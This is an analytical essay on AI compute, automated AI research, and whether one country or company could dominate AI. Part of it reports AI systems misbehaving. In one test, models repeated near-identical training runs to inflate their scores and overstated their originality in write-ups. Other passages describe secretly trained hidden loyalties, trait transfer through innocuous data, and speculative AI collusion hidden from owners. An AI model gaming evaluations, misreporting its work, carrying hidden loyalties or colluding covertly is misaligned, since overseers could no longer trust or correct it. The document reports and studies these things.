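Much may depend on how well AI researchers can predict the results of big experiments from small ones. If a test at a thousandth of the full scale were just as informative, a company could run a thousand times as many with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage of this kind wouldn't change their conclusions. But if AI kept getting better at making these predictions, compute would limit research less and less.

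Besides a shortage of compute for experiments, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers shortages for running the AI researchers and for training their successors, either of which could also hold up the loop. A way to run an existing model with less compute can take effect immediately, but an idea for a smarter model may need a new training run before it helps anyone do research.

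OpenAI's experience suggests that chips are scarce inside a frontier developer. In August 2026 it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the chips allocated to one kind of research on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that staff quickly found other uses for the freed chips, which offset about 85% of the fall, so they evidently had experiments waiting. OpenAI expects that compute may hold back progress more as other bottlenecks disappear.

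### Who would gain from the loop?

A country with ten times its rival's compute can run ten times as many AI researchers and ten times as many experiments if both have the same software. It therefore does ten times as much research whether σ is high or low. The value of σ matters when the rival has better software.

Suppose the smaller country has a tenth of the larger one's chips, but its software is 20 times as efficient. It can then run twice as many AI researchers. If labour and experiments are close substitutes, it does about twice as much research as the larger country. If experiments are the bottleneck, the additional researchers mostly wait for experiments to run, and the larger country still does about ten times as much research.

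A small holder of compute could therefore win with a head start, but only if experiments aren't the bottleneck, and the head start would probably have to be large. The country with better software has already made the easier discoveries, so it needs more research for each further doubling. In Whitfill and Wu's model, with substitutes and no duplicated work, a country whose rival has R times as much compute improves its software at the same rate only if its software is already better by a factor of:

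R^(r/(r−1))

With r at 2, this is simply R squared:

| Rival's advantage in compute | Software lead needed to keep pace | Years of progress at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 times | 1.3 |
| 3 times | 9 times | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 100 times | 4.2 |

The smaller country pulls away only if its software lead is large enough to outweigh its compute disadvantage. If the lead is smaller, the larger country catches up even without copying anything. With r at 1.5, overcoming a tenfold compute disadvantage would take a thousandfold software lead.

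At the end of 2025, the largest of the five American frontier developers had about three times as much compute as the smallest. A company that automated its research before the others might gain a ninefold lead in software within months, because its software would improve much faster than it does now. A head start could therefore decide which American company comes out ahead. A Chinese developer with a tenth of its American rival's compute would have much more trouble winning this way, because it would have to double its software's efficiency nearly seven times before the rival automated its own research, and do so with far fewer chips.

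If experiments are the bottleneck, the country with the most chips benefits most, but its lead doesn't keep growing, because its software improves only about as fast as it can add compute for experiments. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year in both countries and neither copies the other, a tenfold compute advantage gives a constant lead of about 30 months. If they share all algorithmic progress, the ordinary catch-up formula gives about 14 months. So automating research wouldn't by itself lengthen the lead in this case, but keeping the results secret could roughly double it.

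Research effort might also substitute for compute at first, with compute becoming a bottleneck later. Existing software surely contains some waste that AI researchers could remove using small experiments. After that, further progress might depend on large ones. In that case, the leader would improve rapidly and then slow down, and whether it gained lasting dominance would depend on how it used the initial burst.

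### What AI researchers could do in 2026

AI was already doing much of the day-to-day work of AI research by the summer of 2026. In its September report, OpenAI estimated that its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

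OpenAI also announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The agents were less useful than people; if they had been equally useful, research labour would have roughly quadrupled. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's compute had grown too, so it's hard to tell how much of the increase came from the agents and how much from the extra compute.

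OpenAI published a follow-up report in November. By then, the median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day. Some used up to $23,000, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
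|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. These percentages cover only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. They understate the agents' progress if researchers hand over harder tasks as agents improve, and they overstate how much of the job AI can do if researchers don't hand over the tasks agents are very bad at.

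Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found a similar trend in publicly available models. They add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

Inventing a new method is different from completing an assigned task. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent an AI training method as good as one from a recent paper by human researchers. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper or could use the internet. Each got 3,000 hours of processor time for experiments.

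Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, apparently by adapting existing techniques. Its method also made training much slower, and adjusting for this lowers the figure to 15%. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

More compute might have helped. OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 could have provided 3,000 hours of processor time in about six seconds. But both models wasted some of the compute they had. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look good, and transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate their scores. They also made the methods seem more original than they were in their write-ups. If human researchers have to check everything, or if AI researchers use scarce chips for worthless experiments, adding copies will speed up research by much less than a proportional amount.

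Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, also fell short of the human method, even though they had probably learned about the paper in training. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to do the same but gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is still far from automating AI research, although it is doing much better than a year earlier.

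*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches the same conclusion from two case studies. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. They did all the engineering without human help, but the unpublished paper's authors rejected both results.

All these tests are small, and Epoch AI's test used a single human paper. Together with OpenAI's figures, they suggest that at the end of 2026 AI can do a large part of the engineering in AI research but is much weaker at deciding what to try and judging whether it worked. If strength in one part of research can't easily make up for weakness in another, those weaknesses limit how much AI can speed up AI research as a whole. But they could disappear within a few model generations, as many others have.

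### When might research become fully automated?

Some observers see the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this disagreement in its report on a workshop it held in July 2025.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recently moved towards the first view. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, from November 2026, he predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was how fast AI had advanced in mathematics.

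Ege Erdil, whom Whitfill and Wu cite on the returns to research, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published two weeks later, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil estimated about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

Patel's and Erdil's dates differ partly because they are forecasting different events. AI could match the best AI researchers years before it automates everything else, so Patel's date for the first and Erdil's for the second could both be right. But Patel's date of 2030 for AI matching experts in every field is hard to reconcile with Erdil's median of 2040.

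How far the progress in mathematics carries over to AI research depends partly on σ. A mathematician needs few resources besides thinking time, and a computer can check a finished proof. An AI researcher often has to train a model to learn whether an idea works, and the result can be noisy, as the repeated runs in Epoch AI's test show. Rapid progress in mathematics is strong evidence that AI will soon be very good at the thinking part of AI research, but much weaker evidence of how far thinking can replace experiments.

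Who would have the most compute also depends on when the loop starts. If it starts before 2030, American companies will probably still have many times as much compute as Chinese ones, unless Washington loosens its export controls and Chinese chip production grows quickly. By 2040, China may have its own advanced lithography machines, and the ratio could be very different from today's.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

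In an essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson argues that a country that led in AI might also pull further ahead through economic growth, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. He starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he uses to mean AI that can do both mental and physical work.

Today, a rich country can't quickly turn its output into more workers. With AGI, it could spend that output on chips and robots, which would produce more output to spend on more chips and robots. Growth would then get faster as the economy got bigger. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

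If growth does behave this way, a head start gets bigger over time. Davidson uses the equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's output at the start, Y(t) is its output after t years, and k is a constant. At any moment the economy grows at a rate of k times its current size. If k is 0.02, a country with an output of 1 starts by growing at 2% a year, and a country half its size at 1%:

| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
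|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 25 | 2 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 40 | 5 | 0.83 | 6 |
| 45 | 10 | 0.91 | 11 |
| 49 | 50 | 0.98 | 51 |

If both had grown at the same constant rate, the ratio would have stayed at 2. Instead, the larger country has 98% of their combined output by year 49. The equation gives it infinite output in year 50, so it must stop applying before then. Davidson thinks world output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly all of it. He thinks this is possible, and that with the best possible technology output could double in weeks.

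The equation assumes that each country relies only on its own resources. But countries trade, and the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of any member. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, far less than its 72% share of AI compute. If the countries that produce the rest traded with one another, they would form the larger economy and would outgrow the United States.

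A country or bloc therefore has to start with more than half of the world's output. Davidson thinks the United States could pass that threshold through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (A 25% share can't rise eightfold, but if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

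Even a country with most of the world's output couldn't easily do without the others, partly because no country can make advanced chips alone. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. The leader would still have more than half of what remained, and if its economy doubled every year, it would regain its earlier output in about 19 months. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, so that its output never fell. Or it might only have to threaten to withdraw to negotiate terms that let it keep growing faster than its partners.

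This reply works better for a bloc that includes the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan than for the United States alone. The bloc would have little to rebuild, whereas the United States on its own would lose most of its supply of new chips just when its growth depended on adding more.

### Why copying is the biggest obstacle

Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. Followers can copy what a leader has to discover, which is how Japan and later China grew so much faster than the United States for decades. To outgrow the world, the leader would have to stop this copying, which Davidson suspects would be extremely hard because spies and hackers steal secrets and customers can take robots and chips apart.

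The leader's own companies would be a further problem, because they would want to sell AI services to factories abroad. A single company could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the profit, but if several competed, the foreign factory owners might keep most of it.

If those factories made robots that could build more robots, the first robots would be spread across the world, and each generation would build the next in the same places. The US government could ban the sales, but American companies would lose a lot of revenue and might lose the customers to Chinese competitors.

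Control over compute gives the leader more power over users of AI than it had over users of earlier technologies. If a German factory rented its AI workers from an American company and the company cut it off, the factory would keep its machines but might lose the intelligence that ran them. Davidson asks whether American companies could instruct their AIs not to help customers copy the technology, or gradually buy up the foreign factories, and leaves both questions open. The company would have much less power over the factory if the factory could run a good enough open-weight model on its own chips.

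Members of a bloc might also worry that they would be cut off next. If 51 of 100 equal parties can cut off the other 49 and outgrow them, then 26 of those 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this has a reason not to join. Davidson doubts that this worry would stop a determined bloc. Members might share an ideology that gives them no wish to split again, or use AI to make commitments they can't break. A single country has less to fear, because its government could prevent half of its economy from breaking away.

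Davidson tentatively concludes that a country or bloc could outgrow the rest of the world if it had more than half of world output, accepted a temporary loss and made a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. He is least sure whether it would make that effort. A lead in compute helps with the first condition, and export controls are a start on the last. But the controls on chips took years to build and some chips still get past them, and they cover a product that only a few companies make. A ban on spreading everything that advanced AI could invent would have to cover a large part of the economy.

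The essay leaves out military responses, but other countries might use force before the leader outgrew them. Growth alone wouldn't give the leader a permanent advantage, because the leader would eventually reach the limits of technology and the others would catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could keep its advantage by claiming resources in space while it was ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so nearly all of it could be captured only in space. A country that had 90% of world output and claimed 90% of the solar system's resources would keep that share after its technological lead had gone.

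### If a company got there first

A company would need more luck than a country, but Davidson thinks it could start from a much smaller lead. It might automate AI research before its competitors and improve its software rapidly for a few months. With better products, it could attract more investment or earn more from each chip, and outbid everyone else for compute. In that case, the company's software lead would have caused the concentration of compute.

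The company would then control nearly all of the world's AI labour, but few factories or machines. The world's productive physical capital is worth about $400 trillion, so the company could not buy most of it. Davidson imagines that the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and has nine months before a competitor catches up. If robots and factories could double that capital every month, the company would end up with $512 trillion. A company could also refuse any deal that gave its technology away, whereas a country would have to restrain its own competing firms from making such deals.

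Davidson originally expected physical capital to double about once a year after AGI. At that rate, the $1 trillion would grow to only about $1.7 trillion in nine months. He later raised his estimate of the company's chances because it would have the more advanced AI that follows a software intelligence explosion, which might design machines that multiply much faster. The company would still have to avoid government intervention during those months, while building industrial power that any government would see as a military threat.

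## Does the number of independent AI powers follow from who holds the compute?

A government could stop such a company only if the company still needed its permission for something, such as buying chips or operating a data centre. Counting chips doesn't show who needs whose permission, so both claims from the beginning can fail. Claim A, that no multipolar outcome occurs if one actor dominates compute, is false if several actors can stay independent anyway. Claim B, that a multipolar outcome arises naturally if no state dominates compute, is false if one actor can still end up in charge.

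Claim A already fits today's world poorly. The United States hosts 72% of AI compute, yet Chinese models are only six to nine months behind. In *The AI Balance of Power*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, Segal calls the AI world bipolar. A defender of claim A could reply that 72% isn't dominance, or that the situation won't last, since Chinese developers still rely on smuggled chips, rented chips and the outputs of American models. Both replies are reasonable, but the first makes claim A true by definition if "dominance" means whatever share would stop China from keeping up.

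### Rival companies in one country

The American developers are a second possible counterexample, if they stay separate. So far, competition has increased. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 was far ahead of all other models in September 2023. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking based on users' votes. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

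The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief, finds that competition has continued. The number of developers whose models give the best performance available at some price rose from two to eight in three years, and developers usually keep such a position for only a few months. The count includes Chinese companies. Because a cheap, weaker model can qualify, the eight companies are not necessarily all at the frontier of capability, but the increase is hard to reconcile with the view that one company has already won the market.

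Korinek and Vipra still see pressure towards fewer developers. A developer pays for research and training once and can then serve extra customers cheaply, so the largest seller has the lowest cost per customer. The fixed cost is also rising fast. They cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier models has grown about 3.1-fold a year. In simplified form, the number of developers the market can support is at most:

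N = M / F

M is the total that customers pay each year minus the cost of running the models, and F is what one developer must spend each year to stay at the frontier. Suppose M is just enough to cover F for five developers today, and F grows 3.1-fold a year. If M grows as fast, all five can survive. If M only doubles each year, it can support three developers after one year, two after two years and one after three.

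Korinek and Vipra don't predict which will grow faster. They compare AI with early internet platforms, which competed at a loss for years before most gave up. Network effects are weaker in AI, because a ChatGPT user gains little when other people join. A few rich owners could also keep unprofitable developers going, as Google and Meta can with their advertising revenue. Some consolidation has already happened without formal takeovers. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid $650 million to license its technology, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with other start-ups.

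### Can a supplier shut a developer down?

A developer is not independent if one supplier can stop it from working, even if it has plenty of customers. Staff at the FTC, an American competition regulator, studied this risk in a January 2025 report on three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in exchange for shares of ownership and revenue, and certain rights to be consulted, exercise control and be exclusive suppliers. All three companies also build their own models, so they were supplying their competitors.

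Korinek and Vipra warned in 2024 that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could use that position to strangle it. OpenAI has since found other suppliers, and Anthropic has spread its purchases even more widely. Hsiao (2026) describes Anthropic's approach as a hedging strategy in *Anthropic's scramble for compute is reshaping how AI labs finance their chips*. One of Anthropic's deals, worth $10 billion, was with Volta, then a seven-month-old start-up.

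Anthropic has committed to enormous spending to gain this independence. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes the company scrambling to meet unexpected demand. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts its chip contracts at about $800 billion. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, so the contracts equal about 45 years of spending at that rate. If its revenue doesn't grow enough to pay for them, its suppliers will have power over it as creditors.

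Less than a third of the compute Anthropic paid for in that half-year served customers, and most went to research and development. If a supplier cut it off, Anthropic could keep serving customers for a while by moving chips away from research, but this would delay its next model.

Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 also shows that owning compute doesn't make a company a strong developer. SpaceX, xAI's parent, struggled to connect the data centre to its other sites because of network delays and mismatched chips, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). SpaceX rented the site to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, almost as much as OpenAI spent on all its cloud compute in 2025. Anthropic had been so short of chips that it tightened its customers' usage limits at busy times of day, according to *xAI is looking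 more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026).

By November, SpaceX made more than half its money by renting compute to Anthropic and Google (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*). Musk had also sidelined some of SpaceX's own AI projects. SpaceX could still cut off both companies, but it would lose much of its income.

Nvidia influences more developers than any cloud company does, because it supplies most cloud companies. It also invests in its customers. Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia equity investments hit $99bn in two years* that Nvidia's holdings rose fourteenfold in the year to July 2026. It has put nearly $50 billion into frontier developers, including $30 billion into OpenAI, and its stake in SpaceX was worth $21 billion. Axios' *Why Nvidia bankrolls its rivals* (2026) adds that Nvidia was discussing a guarantee of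 up to $250 billion for an OpenAI data centre project.

Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a professor of antitrust law, told Godoy that this gives Nvidia a reason to refuse chips to OpenAI's competitors or sell to them on worse terms. Nvidia replied that every customer would remain a top priority. In an April 2026 interview with Patel, Jensen Huang said that Nvidia sets a price and fills orders in the sequence they arrive, although a customer whose data centre isn't ready may have to wait. He said it never sells scarce chips to the highest bidder, and that it tries to invest in all the leading developers because it doesn't want to pick winners.

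If Nvidia allocates chips by a simple queue, that helps keep the number of developers up, since an auction would favour the richest. Outsiders can't check whether it does. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* reports that Huang closely monitors how the company divides its chips among cloud customers, which suggests that it uses more discretion than a queue would need.

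Nvidia can't easily destroy a large developer, because the developer can buy other companies' chips. Huang told Patel that Anthropic turned to Google and Amazon, which design their own chips, because they invested billions in it when Nvidia couldn't. Nvidia also needs its customers. The Information's *Nvidia’s Growing Dependence On a Few Big Customers* reports that a handful of buyers account for a growing share of its sales. But competing chips may become harder to get. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) reports that Nvidia is reserving capacity at nearly every stage of its supply chain through 2028.

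The big American developers therefore seem fairly safe from any one supplier, although a new developer without $800 billion of contracts would be much more exposed. If the big developers stay safe, claim A is false when we count companies.

### How a weaker state could hold out

Claim A could also fail for states, because a country with little compute might be able to defend its place with nuclear weapons, which discourage attacks on its data centres and let its government refuse demands. If China launched 300 warheads and an AI-designed defence stopped 99% of them, three would still arrive. To give China orders, an American government would have to be almost certain that it could disable the weapons first, for example by tracking every submarine and mobile launcher. Advanced AI might eventually make that possible, so nuclear weapons may protect a weaker pole for only a limited time.

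States could also threaten the AI projects themselves. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a system of deterrence based on such threats, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state seems close to building AI that would let it dominate the others, or that it might lose control of, its rivals have a strong reason to sabotage the project. If every state expects sabotage, none will try to build such AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in roughly this position, because data centres are easy to find and hard to protect.

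Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions that a state could take against a rival's AI project. The state would start by spying. It could then secretly damage training runs through hackers or insiders, openly attack data centres and their power supply with cyberweapons, and finally bomb them. To make the system more stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states explain this ladder to one another, build data centres far from cities and accept some inspection. They oppose a crash programme to build superintelligence first, partly because it would invite sabotage.

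The logic of the threat fits into a simple condition. A rival gains from an attack if:

p × q × L > C

Here p is the chance that the project would otherwise lead to domination, q is the chance that the attack prevents it, L is the loss from being dominated, and C is what the attacker loses by attacking, including through retaliation. If L is 100, p is 50% and q is 20%, attacking is worthwhile if C is less than 10.

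Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find p hard to judge. They can watch chips and data centres, but a breakthrough in algorithms might not show up in either. A state could therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. No clear line separates ordinary progress from a bid for domination, whereas everyone can recognise a nuclear attack.

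In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford doubts that an attack would reliably succeed, which concerns q. The numbers support him, at least for bombing. Even Colossus 2 has less than a tenth of American compute. Destroying half of all American compute would cut a tenfold lead over China to fivefold, or from about 14 months to 10 at the growth rates used earlier. Copies of the best models would probably survive elsewhere.

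An exchange of attacks would also hurt the weaker side more. If each country had destroyed a million of the other's H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, China would have lost half its compute and the United States 7%. Covert sabotage looks more useful to a weaker state than bombing, because corrupting one important training run could waste months of work without destroying any chips. But sabotage is a weak deterrent, because the state has to keep the threat secret.

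Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that states have no better option than deterrence, even if it is imperfect. The threat doesn't have to be certain to matter, since a government might hold back from a risky project if it thought there was a one-in-three chance of war.

If MAIM works, a country could dominate compute without being able to dictate to its rivals, and it could build the most powerful AI only if they tolerated it. Strictly speaking, no country would then be a pole, because each would need the others' permission, but the outcome would still be much closer to multipolar than unipolar.

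### What would turn several developers into one

So far, the American developers are separate because their government allows it. The government has more power to direct them than to own them. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, a president can make companies put national defence orders ahead of other customers and can allocate scarce materials and services. The Biden administration used the act in 2023 to make developers report their largest training runs. An old law on military conscription also lets the president take over a plant if its owner refuses to give priority to certain military orders.

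The courts have limited such powers before. In 1952, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that the president had no authority to do so without Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes. Congress could pass a law to nationalise AI developers, which would give the government their chips, buildings and models, but the government couldn't force the researchers to stay.

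The government can put pressure on a company without any of this. Segal describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic was independent enough to object, but the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, apparently to punish it and intimidate other companies. The Pentagon did this even while American forces were using Anthropic's model Claude in operations in Iran.

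The Chinese government faces fewer legal obstacles. A 2017 law requires companies and citizens to support state intelligence work, and a 2010 law lets the government requisition civilian property when it mobilises for defence. Segal thinks Chinese companies and the state sometimes have different interests, but that the Communist Party is clearly in command. The case for counting Moonshot and Alibaba as separate poles is therefore weaker than the case for OpenAI and Google.

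In 2024 the USCC recommended to Congress that the United States set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI. If such a project pooled the compute of the five frontier developers, it would have more than three times as much as OpenAI, the largest of them. At the growth rates used earlier, tripling a developer's compute is equivalent to six or seven months of progress. That alone would probably not eliminate China as a pole. It would reduce several American poles to one, leaving two poles in total, unless the pooled project also started a software explosion.

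A small group could also bring the country's AI under single control by taking over the government. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine this in *AI-Enabled Coups*. In the past, anyone seizing power needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and the attempt could fail if enough of them refused. If AI systems can do their jobs, the group needs far fewer human supporters.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways to gain such power. A head of state could insist on military and government AI that openly obeys only them. A company's leaders, or someone who infiltrates the company, could secretly train its models to be loyal to them, and the army might then buy those models. If the models help build their successors, they could pass on the hidden loyalty. Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the best AI for planning, hacking and designing weapons, while everyone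 who might stop them had only much weaker AI.

Such a coup would put US compute under unified control, which is what the argument for claim A most clearly lacks today. The new rulers could order all the developers to pool their chips and stop selling abroad, without worrying about courts or shareholders. Because the United States has 72% of the world's compute, this could be a step towards a unipolar world. A coup in a country with 5% would be a disaster for its people but would leave the other poles in place.

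### Spread-out compute with one winner

Claim B can fail because equal compute makes a small software lead more important. Having more chips gives a holder some protection against a rival with better software, and nobody has that protection when everyone has the same number of chips.

Suppose two countries have equal, constant compute and have fully automated AI research. Neither can copy the other, AI researchers can make up for a lack of experiments, and each doubling of research input doubles software efficiency twice (r = 2). One country starts with software that is 10% better. If the other needs six months for its first doubling, the lead grows as follows:

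| Months | Leader's software advantage |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 times |
| 12 | 1.3 times |
| 18 | 2.6 times |
| 19 | 7.8 times |

In the model, the lead barely changes for a year and then grows very rapidly. The model can't hold for much longer than that, because it soon implies infinite progress. Its assumptions also favour the leader. The lead stays small if experiments are the bottleneck, or if the follower steals the leader's methods every few months, but an equal distribution of chips doesn't guarantee either condition.

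An equal distribution of compute may not stay equal. If five holders had equal shares, three of them could merge or form an alliance and have 60% of the compute. Many owners might also rent most of their compute to the developer with the best product, as SpaceX did with Colossus 1. That developer would then use most of the compute even though ownership was still spread out.

An actor could also take or disable other people's compute. A host government can seize a data centre on its soil, and hackers can attack one from anywhere. Hijacked chips are hard to keep, because the owner can cut the power. Disabling them is easier and could be enough, because it raises the attacker's share of the compute that remains. If five actors each have 20% of the world's compute and one of them disables three-quarters of what the others have, its share rises to 50%. Stealing a model spreads power instead, because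 the victim keeps its copy and another actor can now run it.

Many holders of compute may also depend on one developer's model. The OECD counts 47 developers of language models for cognitive tasks in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024, but the overwhelming majority of leading models come from the United States or China. It warns that countries that rely on foreign AI could face high prices, interruptions, export controls or selective access to the best models. Segal suggests that AI companies could cut off weaker states in a dispute over taxes or regulation. If thirty countries each had 3% of the world's compute and all rented the same model from one company, that company could have great power over them even if it owned no chips.

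Choosing among several models doesn't always protect a country, because they may all depend on the same cloud provider, chip supplier or distribution platform, as Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*. Running a downloaded model on local chips protects a country better, but the model could still contain a hidden loyalty of the kind Davidson and colleagues describe. If thirty countries used that model in their armies, whoever planted the loyalty would have influence in all thirty.

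The most speculative possibility is that AI systems cooperate with one another instead of with their owners. They could then act together even if they ran in rival countries, forming what Bostrom describes as a singleton without a ruler. Copies of the same model are the most likely to do this, because they have the same training and may have the same aims.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that models can also pass on traits through seemingly unrelated data. They gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. This worked when both models started from the same base model but generally failed when they didn't. Countries that adapt the same open-weight model might therefore end up with systems that are more alike than they realise. A shared preference for owls is very far from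 a shared plan to disobey, and the systems would also need to communicate without their owners noticing. But if the systems did cooperate, spreading the chips among more owners wouldn't prevent a single AI power.

### What "naturally" would require

For several AI powers to emerge and last without anyone arranging it, each would need a supply of compute that the others couldn't cut off. Nearly every frontier developer outside China relies on the same Taiwanese factories, so either supply would have to become much more separate, or the suppliers would have to depend on one another so heavily that none would risk cutting off supply.

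Independent AI powers would also need separate developers, each with its own staff and the ability to build the next model as well as run the current one. The market has produced several such developers in the United States and China. Almost everywhere else, governments would have to pay for them. Whether the American developers stay separate depends partly on what the US government does.

Progress would have to be slow enough for followers to catch up before a lead became decisive. A lag of six to nine months matters little if the leader needs ten years to turn better AI into control over others, but followers that far behind are too late if the leader needs only three months, even if they have as many chips. The speed of automated AI research could therefore matter more to claim B than the distribution of compute.

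Finally, a multipolar outcome would require that no actor be able to disable the rest. Countries would need secure data centres, backups of their models and perhaps some way to retaliate. This condition is the hardest to verify, because a state that found a way to shut down its rivals' data centres would have strong reason to keep it secret until the attack.

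## Should governments spread compute or concentrate it?

Governments can influence most of these conditions through export controls, subsidies, security rules and treaties, but people disagree about whether having several AI powers would be good. Each additional power is a check on the others, but it could also start a war, lose control of an AI system or let someone steal one.

### A lead for the democracies

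Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that the United States and its allies should stay well ahead of China. It first warns that a dictatorship could use advanced AI to do the work of surveillance and repression, which has always required large numbers of people. Anthropic also expects AI to affect the military balance quickly, because the first government to get a new capability could field it within weeks.

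Anthropic compares two versions of 2028. In one, the US has closed the gaps in its chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, it has done neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic thinks a close race would make AI less safe because companies would rush their models out and governments would hesitate to regulate them. It also says Chinese developers take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety tests. In US government tests that used a common trick to get around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

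Ending distillation might be enough to give the United States a 12-month lead over China, the bottom of Anthropic's 12-to-24-month range, but reaching the top would require American companies to keep most of their methods secret. The catch-up formula gives a Chinese lag of 14 to 30 months, depending on how much the two countries share advances in algorithms. The measured lag is only six to nine months, partly because of distillation.

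In Anthropic's preferred scenario, a few developers lead, all of them American. That would create several poles if we count companies, but at most one full pole and one partial one if we count countries. The policies meant to bring this about would also protect Anthropic from its cheapest competitors, which is a reason to check the argument carefully.

One objection is that a large lead could provoke a war instead of preventing one. Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression, but Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, replies that China could see it as leaving little time to act. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became durable.

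Both could be right, because a lead might provoke rivals while it is growing but deter them once it is overwhelming. Much depends on how long Beijing expects the lead to last. It has little reason to risk a war if it thinks it will catch up in a year or two, but much more reason if it expects an intelligence explosion to make the lead permanent. American talk of "locking in" an advantage may therefore itself be dangerous.

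Another objection is that nothing guarantees the leader will stay restrained. Anthropic's point about repression applies to any government, including an elected one. Supporters can answer that courts, elections and a free press make abuse less likely in the United States than in China. That is true today, but those checks depend partly on the people whose work AI would take over.

Bauschard adds that Amodei warns AI may escape human control, but when discussing China assumes that governments will keep control of it. Being first doesn't help the leader if it can't control its AI.

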